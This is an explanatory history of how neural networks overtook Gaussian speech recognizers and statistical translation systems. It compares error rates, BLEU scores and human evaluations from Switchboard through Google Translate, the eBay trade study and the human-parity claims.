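| Year | System | WER, Switchboard part of Hub5 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge, GMM-HMM | 19.3% |
| 2002 | Cambridge, GMM-HMM | 16.4% |
| 2011 | Microsoft, deep hybrid, single pass | 16.1% |
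| 2011 | Microsoft, deep hybrid, speaker adaptation | 15.5% |
| 2014 | IBM, combined networks | 10.4% |
| 2015 | IBM, combined networks | 8.0% |

In 2011, the adapted network made only about 5% fewer errors than Cambridge's system of nine years earlier. Cambridge had used these recordings during development, and its system took 320 times the length of the audio to transcribe it. But Microsoft's language model used the Fisher transcripts, which didn't exist in 2002. The table leaves out the GMM-HMMs built after 2002, the best of which may have had lower error rates than Microsoft's network.

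After 2011, errors on this test fell by almost half in four years, or about 15% a year. This is close to the pace of the EARS laboratories between 2003 and 2004, so progress in the neural period wasn't unusually fast compared with the best years of GMM-HMM systems. The overlap between training and test speakers can't explain much of the fall, since the error rate on CallHome also dropped by more than half, from about 31% for Cambridge's 2000 system to 14.1% for IBM's in 2015.

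The new recognizers also depended on the old ones. In 2015, IBM still used a GMM-HMM with 300,000 Gaussians to label the training frames for its networks, and Saon and his co-authors thought a strong Gaussian baseline contributed to good results. Laboratories could therefore adopt deep networks and keep the tools they had built over the previous twenty years.

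## Controlled comparisons in translation, 2013 to 2017

Researchers first used neural networks in translation much as they had in speech recognition, to compute one of the scores inside the existing system. In 2014, adding such a network raised the score of BBN's Arabic system by 3.0 BLEU points. Researchers then trained a single network to do the entire translation, with no phrase table, reordering model or separate language model. On one English-to-French test, these single networks went from 2.2 points behind the best statistical system in 2014 to 4.2 points ahead in 2016.

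### Neural scores inside a statistical system

The first neural component was a language model, which predicts the next word from lists of numbers that represent the previous words. It was slow, so laboratories often used it only for rescoring, in which the statistical system produces its 1,000 or so best translations and the network's scores help select one. In BBN's system, the network added 0.9 BLEU points in Arabic and 0.4 in Chinese.

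Other groups gave the network the foreign sentence as well. Four such models had gained only 0.2 to 0.6 points over the strongest baselines reported for them, so in 2013 neural networks could easily have looked like one more small refinement. Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, got much more from a simple design:

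**P(T | S) ≈ the product over i of P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₃, Sᵢ)**

Here tᵢ is the i-th English word and Sᵢ is a window of 11 foreign words, centred on the one that tᵢ translates. The network therefore predicts each word from 14 others. A table of counts couldn't do this, because hardly any 15-word combination occurs twice in the training text.

The table gives BLEU scores on NIST's 2012 material. The Arabic documents are the ones NIST had kept secret until that year.

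| System | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Best official entry, 2012 | 49.5 | 32.6 |
| BBN's full system, no neural parts | 48.9 | 33.0 |
| With neural language model | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| With joint model and its variants | 52.8 | 34.7 |
| Simple system | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Simple system with joint model and its variants | 49.7 | 32.2 |

In Arabic, the joint model improved the simple system by 6.3 points, about as much as all the refinements that BBN's engineers had added over the years. It improved the full system by only half as much, presumably because the network and the refinements corrected some of the same mistakes. Deep networks had also improved speech recognizers less when the recognizers already had speaker adaptation.

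The Arabic column also contains a hint that progress in statistical translation slowed after 2012. BBN had the best official entry that year, and its 2014 system without neural parts scored 0.6 points lower on the same documents. Between 2008 and 2012, BBN had gained 1.9 points a year. However, the 2012 entry may already have included a neural language model, and by 2014 the laboratory was putting at least some of its effort into neural networks.

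A standard version of the network would have taken about 11 seconds per foreign word. Devlin and colleagues trained it so that its raw scores were already close to probabilities, which avoided a sum over 32,000 possible words, and they computed much of the first layer in advance. These changes cut the time to less than a thousandth of a second and lowered the BLEU score by 0.3 points. The network was then fast enough to use during the search. On Arabic web forums, it added 1.6 points to a system with a neural language model when used this way, but only 0.3 when used for rescoring.

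### One network for the whole translation

A few months later, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated with nothing but neural networks. Their design has two parts. The encoder reads the source sentence word by word and updates a list of numbers after each one. The final list, v, represents the whole sentence. The decoder starts from v and produces the translation one word at a time:

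**P(y₁ … y_T | x) = the product over t of P(y_t | v, y₁ … y_{t−1})**

Here x is the source sentence and y₁ to y_T are the words of the translation. Both parts are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network built to retain information over many steps. Training adjusts all the weights together to make the human translations in the training data more probable.

Sutskever and colleagues trained their networks on 12 million English-French sentence pairs. Each network had 384 million weights and took about ten days to train on eight graphics processors. Five networks together scored 34.8 on the WMT 2014 news test, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline. The researchers called this the first time a purely neural system had clearly beaten such a baseline on a large task, but the best statistical system at WMT 2014 scored 37.0.

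Using the networks to rescore the baseline's 1,000 best translations of each sentence raised its score from 33.3 to 36.5. An oracle choosing among the same candidates would have scored about 45. Oracle scores are optimistic, but the statistical system could probably already produce much better translations than the ones it chose.

### Long sentences and attention

The list v has the same length for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty, which can make long sentences harder to translate. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) showed that an encoder-decoder with 1,000 units in each part did much worse as sentences grew longer. In one English sentence, a doctor may admit a patient "based on his status as a health care worker". The model's French translation began correctly but ended by basing the decision on his state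 of health.

Sutskever and colleagues had little trouble with long sentences, partly because they fed in the source words backwards. If the source is "a b c" and the translation "α β γ", each source word normally comes three steps before its translation. With the source reversed, the distances are one, three and five steps. The average is the same, but the first words are now next to each other, which probably made the connection between them easier to learn. This change alone raised the score of a single network from 25.9 to 30.6. Their encoder also passed on a summary of 8,000 numbers. A fixed-size summary therefore did not always prevent a network from translating long sentences well, though reversal should help less when the two languages order their words very differently.

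Bahdanau and colleagues removed the single summary. Their encoder reads the sentence in both directions and keeps a separate list of numbers, h_j, for each source position j. Before writing word i, the decoder scores every position, converts the scores to weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average:

**e_ij = a(s_{i−1}, h_j)**

**α_ij = exp(e_ij) / the sum over k of exp(e_ik)**

**c_i = the sum over j of α_ij × h_j**

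Here s_{i−1} is the decoder's current state, a is a small network that scores each position's relevance, and c_i is the weighted average that the decoder uses to choose word i. This method is called attention. For example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne" in French. If the three English words score 0, 1 and 4 when the decoder is about to write "zone", their weights are 1.7%, 4.7% and 93.6%, so the average consists almost entirely of the numbers for "Area". The decoder then computes new weights for the next word. The network learns the scoring from sentence pairs, without a separate program to align the words.

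The BLEU scores below are for single networks on the same WMT 2014 test.

| System | All sentences | Sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| With attention | 26.8 | 34.2 |
| With attention, trained much longer | 28.5 | 36.2 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 | 35.6 |

Attention added almost nine points, but the statistical baseline was still nearly five points ahead on the full test. The best network beat the baseline only on sentences made up entirely of its 30,000 most frequent words, so unknown words were probably its main remaining weakness. The baseline was also trained on an additional 418 million words of text in one language.

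### Unknown words and untranslated text

The decoder computes a score for every word in its vocabulary at each step, so large vocabularies require a lot of computation. Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues recorded which source word each unknown word in the translation came from, and replaced the unknown words afterwards. According to figures collected in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), this raised the translation score of a group of LSTMs from 35.6 to 37.5, slightly above the best statistical system of 2014.

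Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch of the University of Edinburgh proposed splitting rare words into subword units. Their method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up whole, while rare ones stay in pieces. The German word "choreographiertes" wasn't in one network's training data. The network received it as "chore", "ograph" and "iertes" and correctly translated it as "choreographed", while a statistical system left it in German.

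Wu and colleagues compared a similar method, wordpieces, with a whole-word network that could copy unknown words from the source. The best wordpiece network scored 39.0 in English to French, compared with 37.9 for the whole-word network, and 24.6 compared with 23.1 in English to German. The number of pieces also mattered, since a French version with 16,000 pieces scored slightly lower than the whole-word network. German probably gained more because it has many compounds and word forms, and because its training set was only about a seventh the size of the French one.

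Back-translation let neural systems use untranslated text. To improve an English-to-German system, researchers first train one from German to English. They use it to translate German text into English, then add the machine-made English and the original German to the training data as sentence pairs. The English may contain mistakes, but the network is still trained to produce German written by people. Statistical systems had always learned from untranslated text through their language models. BBN's 2014 system, for instance, used 5 billion words of it.

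### Professional corrections and public rankings

BLEU tended to underrate neural output, so human assessments are more informative. One came from the 2015 evaluation at IWSLT, a yearly meeting on speech translation, where a neural system made fewer errors than four statistical ones on English-to-German talks. *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) examined the types of error. Professional translators had corrected each system's output, and a program compared the output with the corrected version to count words in the wrong grammatical form, wrong words, and words in the wrong place.

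*Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of such studies, reports that later work on English to French confirmed the conclusions. The neural system was better at reordering nouns but made more mistakes with names. The advantage in word order makes sense, because a phrase-based system penalizes translating source phrases out of order, while attention can move to any position without a penalty. Names are often rare, and a neural system may replace one with something more familiar.

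*Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* describes a small study of English-to-Croatian news translation in which two annotators marked every error in 100 sentences. The neural system made 54% fewer errors than the phrase-based one.

WMT tested more systems. In its 2015 and 2016 rounds, judges ranked several translations of a sentence from best to worst. A ranking of five translations gives ten pairwise comparisons, and the organizers combined these into an overall order of systems. WMT (2016) reports that 150 annotators spent 939 hours on the 2016 rankings. The neural entries that year included systems from Edinburgh, a joint team at New York University and Montreal, and the company MetaMind. Neural systems won in almost every translation direction they entered, but the laboratories had different resources and skills, so the rankings don't show how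 much of the difference came from the method.

### Thirty directions on the same documents

Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016), in *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, controlled the training data more strictly. They used 11 million sentences that United Nations (UN) translators had produced in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, giving 30 translation directions. The statistical and neural systems learned from the same sentences and translated the same 4,000 new ones. The statistical systems resembled the UN's own. Each neural system trained for eight days on one gaming graphics card.

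The phrase-based statistical system was clearly ahead only from French to Spanish. When Chinese was one of the two languages, the neural system led by 7 to 9 BLEU points. Phrase-based translation is known to handle Chinese word order poorly, so the researchers also tried a hierarchical statistical system, whose phrases can contain gaps for other phrases. Between Chinese and English, its gain over the phrase-based system was less than half the neural system's. From French and Russian into English, where the phrase-based and neural systems had been close, the hierarchical system was the best of the three until the neural networks trained for another eight days.

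The neural scores came from combining the last four saved versions of each network, which raised scores by as much as two BLEU points. Some of the smaller leads may depend on this. But averaging the weights of eight saved versions into a single network worked about as well, so the gain didn't require running several networks at translation time. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues used only BLEU and wanted to confirm the results with human judges.

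### Google's side-by-side ratings

Wu and colleagues compared Google's neural system with the phrase-based one it was about to replace. They used 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each language direction. People fluent in both languages saw the two systems' translations and a human translation side by side, and scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap closed |
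|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The neural system did better in all six directions. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in translation errors of roughly 60%, but this figure measures how much of the ratings gap between the old system and human translators the new one closed, not a count of errors. The new system closed only 25% to 49% of the gap between the old system's ratings and a perfect score of 6.

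The human translations averaged only 4.6 to 5.5, which suggests that the raters were strict, the translators uneven, or both. The researchers disagreed with some ratings. One sentence from a separate test described a dog walker finding a woman in a quarry. The phrase-based system's French translation got a 6 despite grammatical mistakes, while the neural system's, which changed the dog walker to a dog sled, got a 2.

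That separate test used public WMT data, so outsiders could examine the systems. Human raters gave the phrase-based system 3.87, the neural system 4.46 and the human translators 4.82. Google then trained the neural system further to maximise a measure similar to BLEU. The system's BLEU score rose by 0.8 points, but its human rating barely changed, from 4.46 to 4.44, so Google left the extra training out of its production system.

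### Where statistical translation still won

To look for weaknesses in neural translation, Koehn and Knowles trained a neural and a statistical system on each of five kinds of German-English text: law, medicine, software, film subtitles and the Koran. They tested every system on all five. On kinds of text the systems had not been trained on, the statistical system had the higher BLEU score in 17 of 20 cases. When both were trained on medical text and tested on law, for example, the statistical system scored 10.2 and the neural system 3.9.

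None of these scores is good, but the two methods failed differently. Given the German for "Look around you", the statistical system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously broken. The neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", a fluent sentence that a reader might accept as correct.

A year earlier, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues had stated the opposite, that neural systems were known to generalize better to unfamiliar text. They didn't test this, so Koehn and Knowles's experiment is better evidence. But its five kinds of text differ unusually widely, so the result may not apply to smaller changes of subject. By 2017, a popular remedy was to train a network on general text first and then briefly on the kind of text it would translate.

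With subword units, statistical systems no longer had a clear advantage on rare words. Koehn and Knowles compared two German-to-English systems with the same BLEU score. The neural system correctly translated 60% of the words missing from its training data, and the statistical one 53%. Both did worst on words that appeared exactly once in the training data, at 52% for the neural system and 49% for the statistical one. Unfamiliar verbs remained difficult. For example, the neural system used "stabbed" to translate a verb describing police closing in on a man. It also left out more words than the statistical system, about 5.9% compared with 3.5%.

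Long sentences were also still a problem for neural translation. In English to Spanish, the neural system was better overall, but the statistical system did better on sentences of about 60 subword units or more. Beyond 80 units, the neural translations were too short, at 86% of the reference length.

Widening the search also eventually made neural translations worse. Each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a thorough search tends to find short translations that the model rates too highly, which is an error in the model rather than the search. Google's system corrected for this by adjusting scores for length and penalizing translations that ignored part of the source. These adjustments raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on the English-to-French development data. Sennrich and Zhang later showed that the most effective remedy for small collections was to choose settings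 suited to them.

### The small neural translators of the 1990s

The idea of translating with a neural network dates back to at least 1997, when Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco published a paper that Bahdanau and colleagues cite as an early example. Nobody seems to have tested why this work didn't lead to a practical system at the time, but the requirements of the 2014 systems suggest two reasons.

One is computation. Sutskever's network used roughly 112 million weights for each French word and 32 million for each English word. Training made 7.5 passes through 348 million French words and 304 million English words, which required about 4 × 10¹⁷ weight updates. The special machine that trained the broadcast news hybrid in 1998 performed about 10¹⁵ in 21 days. Even with the far larger memory it would have needed, that machine would have taken over 20 years to train one translation network.

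The other reason is data. Koehn, Och and Marcu built their phrase-based system of 2003 from 320,000 sentence pairs, a small fraction of the 12 million that Sutskever and colleagues used. With settings typical of 2017, neural systems trained on a few million words still translated far worse than statistical ones. If a laboratory in the 1990s had managed to train a large network, the network would probably have translated worse than a word-based statistical system.

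### A faster change than in speech

Neural networks had taken about twenty years to overtake Gaussian systems in speech recognition. In translation, they won most of the language directions they entered at WMT little more than two years after the first large encoder-decoders appeared. Translation researchers could start with graphics processors, large collections of translated text and training methods that others had already tested on speech and images.

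The change was also more complete in translation than in speech. Speech laboratories had replaced one component and kept most of the old recognizer. BBN's joint model was a similar partial change, because the statistical decoder still did the translating. But the field moved almost immediately to the encoder-decoder, which didn't need a phrase table, word alignments or a reordering model, so years of work on them lost most of their value.

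BLEU scores rose less abruptly than the switch from statistical to neural systems suggests. The best score on the English-to-French test rose from 37.0 in 2014 to 41.2 in 2016, achieved by a combination of Google's networks. That is 2.1 points a year, hardly faster than BBN's statistical system had improved on Arabic before 2012. However, this comparison probably understates the improvement after 2014, because the Arabic test used four reference translations and BLEU is biased against neural systems.

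Some of the improvement also came from greater computing power. Google trained a basic English-to-French network for six days on 96 graphics processors, using about seven times the processor time that Sutskever and colleagues had needed for one of their networks. Google's best score came from combining eight networks.

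## Deployed systems and comparisons with people

Google put a deep neural network into its phone speech recognizer in 2012 and a neural system into Google Translate in 2016. Both products improved, although most of the evidence comes from Google itself. Between those dates, eBay increased its foreign sales by installing a better translation system of the older, statistical kind. By 2017, the best neural recognizers made about as many errors as professional transcribers on Switchboard calls. On less formal calls, careful transcribers still made clearly fewer errors.

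### Speech recognition in products

Microsoft's *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* describes a 2012 update to the company's audio and video indexing service as the first commercial release of a deep-network recognizer. In the company's tests, the network made 10% to 20% fewer errors than the best established methods and used about 30% less processing time. The reduction in errors was useful but much smaller than the reduction of about a third that Seide and his co-authors had measured on telephone calls.

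Google followed with the Jelly Bean version of its Android phone software. Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, put the reduction in errors at over 20%. That figure comes from the experiment in which the error rate on voice input fell from 16.0% to 12.3%. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, trained the network on nearly 6,000 hours of speech. Most of it had no human transcript, so they used the output of the old Gaussian recognizer and kept the parts with the highest confidence scores. The network still outperformed the old recognizer. People had transcribed the test recordings, so the network couldn't score well just by reproducing the old recognizer's output.

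Combining the two recognizers lowered the error rate further, to 11.8%, so the old one still got some words right that the network missed. The main obstacle was training time. Each full pass through the speech took 321 hours on one graphics processor, and training took about six passes, or roughly 80 days.

Vanhoucke attributed the success of neural networks, after what he called a "20-year dry-spell", to larger speech collections, faster computers and a better understanding of how to scale up training. More data may help explain why a large network worked in 2012 when smaller ones had lost in the 1990s, but it can't explain the network's lead over the Gaussian system, which had been trained on much more speech.

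Some products kept using the old method, Gaussian mixtures, for years. Beaufays (2015), in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, writes that the service used them from its launch in 2009 until Google replaced them with recurrent networks. Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, announced a second generation of neural networks for voice search to replace those of 2012.

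In January 2017, Google's Jeff Dean said that the company's word error rate had fallen by more than 30% since 2012 and credited neural networks, according to VentureBeat's *Google has slashed its speech recognition word error by more than 30* (2017). It isn't clear whether he was counting from the Gaussian system or from the first network. If he meant the Gaussian system, the first network had already brought most of the gain, and the next four years may have added only about 10%. If he meant the first network, errors had fallen by nearly half in total. Users' requests had probably also changed over those years, so neither reading isolates the improvement in the technology.

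### Google Translate's "single leap"

Google switched Chinese-to-English translation to its neural system in September 2016. Scientific American described it as the first widely available translation system based entirely on deep learning. In November the company extended it to translation between English and eight languages, which covered over 35% of queries. Google's *Found in translation* claims that Translate was improving "more in a single leap than we've seen in the last ten years combined".

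The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) reports that the neural system scored seven BLEU points higher than the old one in an early English-to-French comparison. Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, said his team had not achieved even half that improvement in the previous four years. Human raters scored the new translations 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 6, roughly the old system's total gain since its launch.

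On the ratings, the leap was about equal to the gains of the previous ten years. Hughes's BLEU comparison covers only four of those years. The seven points come from an internal test, and on the public English-to-French test Google's best neural score was only 4.2 points above the best statistical one. The claim is roughly right for the first languages, but the evidence doesn't establish that the leap was larger than the previous ten years' gains.

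Starting in 2006 also favors the claim, because Translate was already statistical by then, so the ten years exclude the improvement that statistical methods had brought over earlier ones. Google also spent part of those years expanding Translate from a few languages to 103, as 9to5Google reports. Adding languages can help users a great deal without raising the score for French.

Hughes's remark is nevertheless some of the best evidence that statistical translation slowed just before the neural systems arrived, because no good public test covers that period. A gain of less than half of seven points over four years is under 0.9 points a year. BBN had gained 1.9 points a year in Arabic up to 2012, though on a different test. The same newspaper article, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, says that Translate's gains in quality had slowed considerably over those four years. This testimony comes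 from one company, which was then promoting the neural replacement.

Switching Google Translate to a neural system took a lot of engineering. In February 2016, the neural system needed ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. Google tested artificial delays and found that users didn't notice when translations took five times as long as usual, but did notice when they took eight times as long. The team got 2,000 more graphics processors for training and concluded that it could only make the product fast enough with Google's new chips for neural networks. Google also had between a hundred and a thousand times as much translated text as the largest public collection. Hughes had first guessed that the replacement would take three years, but it took about nine months.

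Google Translate later made a second improvement of similar size while remaining a neural system. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) reports an average gain of five BLEU points over the 2016 neural system across more than 100 languages, and seven points for the 50 languages with the least training data. It describes this as comparable to the gain from the original switch to neural translation. Google had changed half of the network to the transformer, a newer design built around attention, and combined it with cleaner web data, back-translation and a single large model that learned many languages together. Human comparisons confirmed the gains. Replacing phrase tables was therefore not the only step that brought a gain of several points, though languages with little data also had the most room to improve.

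Salim Roukos of IBM, a co-inventor of BLEU, told Communications of the ACM that deep learning's improvement in translation "has not been as great" as in speech and image recognition.

### The trade effect of a statistical system

Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) measured whether better translations changed what people did, which Google's ratings and BLEU scores do not show. Their paper, *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, studied eBay, which replaced Bing Translator with its own system in 2014. For Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America, the new system began translating search queries into English in May and item titles into Spanish in July.

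The economists compared US exports on eBay to these countries with US exports on eBay to all other countries, before and after the change. This design is called difference-in-differences:

**log(exports to country c in month t) = β × (1 if c has the new system in month t, otherwise 0) + country effect + month effect + exchange-rate effect + error**

The country effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Mexico buying more than Peru. The month effect accounts for changes that affect every country, such as Christmas shopping. β measures the extra growth in exports to the countries that got the new translations. The method assumes that exports to both groups would otherwise have grown in parallel, as they had in the year before.

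| Measure and comparison group | Six months before and after | Twelve months before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity sold, compared with other countries on eBay | +17.5% | +20.9% |
| Value sold, compared with other countries on eBay | +13.1% | +17.0% |
| Value sold, compared with all US exports to the same countries | +11.8% | +13.3% |

The last row is included in case sellers had merely shifted goods from other countries to Latin America. The pattern of sales is also consistent with translation having caused the increase. The increase was larger for items with longer titles, for goods such as clothing and antiques that lack standard product codes, and for inexperienced buyers. The number of newly registered buyers did not grow unusually fast, which makes an advertising campaign an unlikely explanation.

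The system was statistical, although the economists and the press presented it as artificial intelligence. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors write that it used statistical models to translate phrase by phrase, with some hand-written rules to protect numbers and brand names. The Bing system it replaced was almost certainly statistical too, since the first widely available neural translator came two years later. So the whole gain came from replacing one statistical system with a better one.

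The new system's advantage probably came largely from training on eBay's own text. Training text similar to the test material had also helped most in the experiments by Turchi and his co-authors. Bing translated the query "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while eBay's system produced "women's clothing". Three language experts judged 500 common queries, and the share with an acceptable translation rose from 84.4% to 91.4%. The share of bad translations therefore fell from 15.6% to 8.6%, which matters because a bad query translation can hide every suitable item from the buyer. ChannelX (2019) gives BLEU scores of 41.0 for Bing and 45.2 for the new system.

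The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* reports that the increase is 10.9% in the journal version of the study, instead of 17.5%. eBay supplied the data and had human experts edit some of the output, and at least one of the economists disclosed a relevant financial relationship. Brynjolfsson warned against generalizing, because the new system needed almost no other changes to the business. But even the lower figure shows that a company could still get considerable value from statistical translation in 2014, the year neural systems first beat a phrase-based baseline. It doesn't show that the best statistical systems in research were still improving.

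### Professional transcribers on the Switchboard test

The usual figure for human error in transcribing telephone conversations was 4%, which Lippmann gave in 1997. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), by a team at Microsoft, points out that his source was only a "personal communication". The team therefore measured human error on the Hub5 2000 recordings. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of speech every week to a transcription company, where one person typed a transcript and a second corrected it. One week the researchers included the test recordings without telling the company.

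The transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's recognizer, which combined several neural networks, had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. The difference of 0.1 percentage points on Switchboard was about 21 words out of about 21,400 and was not statistically significant. The individual recognizers had error rates of 6.4% to 7.7% on Switchboard, so they matched the transcribers only when combined.

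IBM then repeated the measurement more carefully in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three selected transcribers studied the conventions of the reference transcripts, then worked independently. They spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and a fourth, senior transcriber checked the results.

| Transcript | WER, Switchboard | WER, CallHome |
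|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription company | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's first transcriber, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM's second transcriber, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's third transcriber, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's recognizer, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's recognizer, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

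IBM took its best transcriber's 5.1% error rate as the human level and concluded that its recognizer had not reached it. If IBM had used the first transcriber instead, its recognizer would have beaten the human level on Switchboard by 0.1 points. On CallHome, all three transcribers had much lower error rates than both machines, so the choice would not have changed the conclusion.

Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, explain why IBM's and Microsoft's figures for human error differ. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, and IBM picked the best of them by their score on the test itself. They could also listen to the whole conversation, while Microsoft's transcribers heard short, separate segments. Context helps most when friends and relatives mention people and events a stranger doesn't know, which may be why the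 gap is so much larger on CallHome. IBM's best transcriber also left out far fewer words.

Instructions affect human error rates because transcripts are scored on written conventions as well as on the words heard. Someone who hears every word correctly but writes a hesitation as "oh" gets an error. Effort matters even more. On the 2003 test recordings, very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick transcribers on 9.6%. A larger group of listeners who could discuss difficult passages would presumably do better still. Stolcke and Droppo ask where to draw the line on human effort, and there is no natural answer. Microsoft measured ordinary commercial transcription, while IBM's measurement came closer to what people can do when they try hard.

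The choice of human error rate also changes the size of the gap that remained in the 2000s. IBM's 2004 error rate of 15.2% was nearly four times Lippmann's figure for people, but only about three times IBM's own later figure.

Stolcke and Droppo also tested whether the recognizer benefited from having 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers in its training data. Its error rate averaged 5.9% on those speakers and 7.5% on the other four. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, averaged 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers were apparently harder to understand. With so few new speakers, the test can't rule out a small advantage from familiar ones.

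Human and machine transcription errors looked alike. At a speech research conference, visitors saw a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance next to the reference transcript and tried to pick out the human one. They succeeded in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The only error peculiar to the machine was confusing "uh", which keeps the speaker's turn, with "uh-huh", which encourages the other person to go on.

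In August 2017, Microsoft announced that its recognizer had reached 5.1% as well. Two years earlier, the median respondent in Moore's survey had expected machines to match the average transcriber in 2030.

### Errors in the reference transcripts

IBM later lowered the Switchboard record to 4.3%. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) quotes three caveats from the IBM researchers. Most of the test speakers also appear in the training data, the researchers had tuned settings on the test itself, and earlier work might have overestimated the human error rate.

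Faria and colleagues also found that many of the remaining "errors" were not made by the recognizer. They paid a professional linguist to check the reference transcripts against the recordings. Some words were wrong, but most of the corrections were to contractions, because a script supplied with the test had changed every "I'm" to "I am", whichever the speaker had said. The team then changed some scoring rules, for instance to stop penalizing systems for leaving out "uh-huh".

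| Recognizer | WER, original references | WER, corrected references | WER, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, research system | 4.63% | 2.72% | 2.30% |
| Microsoft, commercial | 8.62% | 6.08% | 4.50% |
| Amazon, commercial | 8.25% | 5.65% | 5.01% |
| Google, commercial | 11.10% | 8.65% | 6.42% |

Under the same rules, two human transcription services had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%. Microsoft's commercial recognizer had an error rate between those two and cost about 3 cents a minute, compared with $2.75 and $1.25 for the services. The services made fewer mistakes in the words they wrote, since many of their errors were omissions. IBM's research system did better than both services on every measure, although it received the recordings already cut into utterances, which usually makes the task easier. The comparison may slightly favour the human services, because the linguist could consult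 their transcripts but not those of the recognizers.

Correcting the references alone lowered the error rate of each of the six recognizers that Faria and colleagues tested by 1.7 to 2.4 points, whatever its quality. Such faults limit how low the measured error rate can fall. Two points would have been a tenth of Cambridge's 19.3% in 2000, but they are over a third of a score near 4.4%. Laboratories that kept using the old references would eventually have seen error rates level off even if their recognizers continued to improve. Microsoft and IBM scored their transcribers against the same references, so the human error rates of 5.1% and 5.9% are probably too high as well.

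### Noise, accents and other languages

A recognizer can do well on Switchboard and fail elsewhere. When Microsoft announced its 5.1% word error rate on Switchboard, it listed several unsolved problems: noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents, and speaking styles and languages with little training data.

Recognizers have since improved greatly in noise. UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports a 2024 study in which Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff compared two recognizers with native listeners of British English. The listeners heard single sentences in static noise or pub noise, from speakers with and without a face mask. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 matched the listeners in pub noise and did better than them in every other condition. Meta's wav2vec 2.0, trained on only 960 hours of English, did worse than the listeners.

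Whisper large-v3 was trained on over 500 years of speech, or about 4.4 million hours. This is within the range that Moore estimated in 2003 a GMM-HMM would need to approach zero errors, though Whisper uses a different method and the tests differ. It is also about 29 times as much speech as Moore estimated a person hears in a lifetime, so recognizers still learn far less efficiently than children do.

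Whisper's mistakes also differed from people's. Listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, whereas Whisper often filled the gap with fluent but wrong words, which are harder for a reader to notice. Chodroff added that considerable difficulties remain in almost all languages other than English.

### Claims of human parity in translation

Google's researchers did not claim in 2016 to have matched human translators. Mike Schuster, who led the project, complained about a headline that said they had, and described the result as "much better than it was before, but not as good as humans".

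Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan and colleagues (2018) had bilingual judges rate translations of news sentences one at a time. The ratings of the best neural systems did not differ significantly from those of professional translations.

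Two replies appeared within the year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the machine and human versions, both as single sentences and as whole documents. The translators had no significant preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences, but clearly preferred the human version when judging whole documents. A judge who doesn't see the previous sentence can't notice that a name has been translated inconsistently or that a pronoun has been given the wrong meaning.

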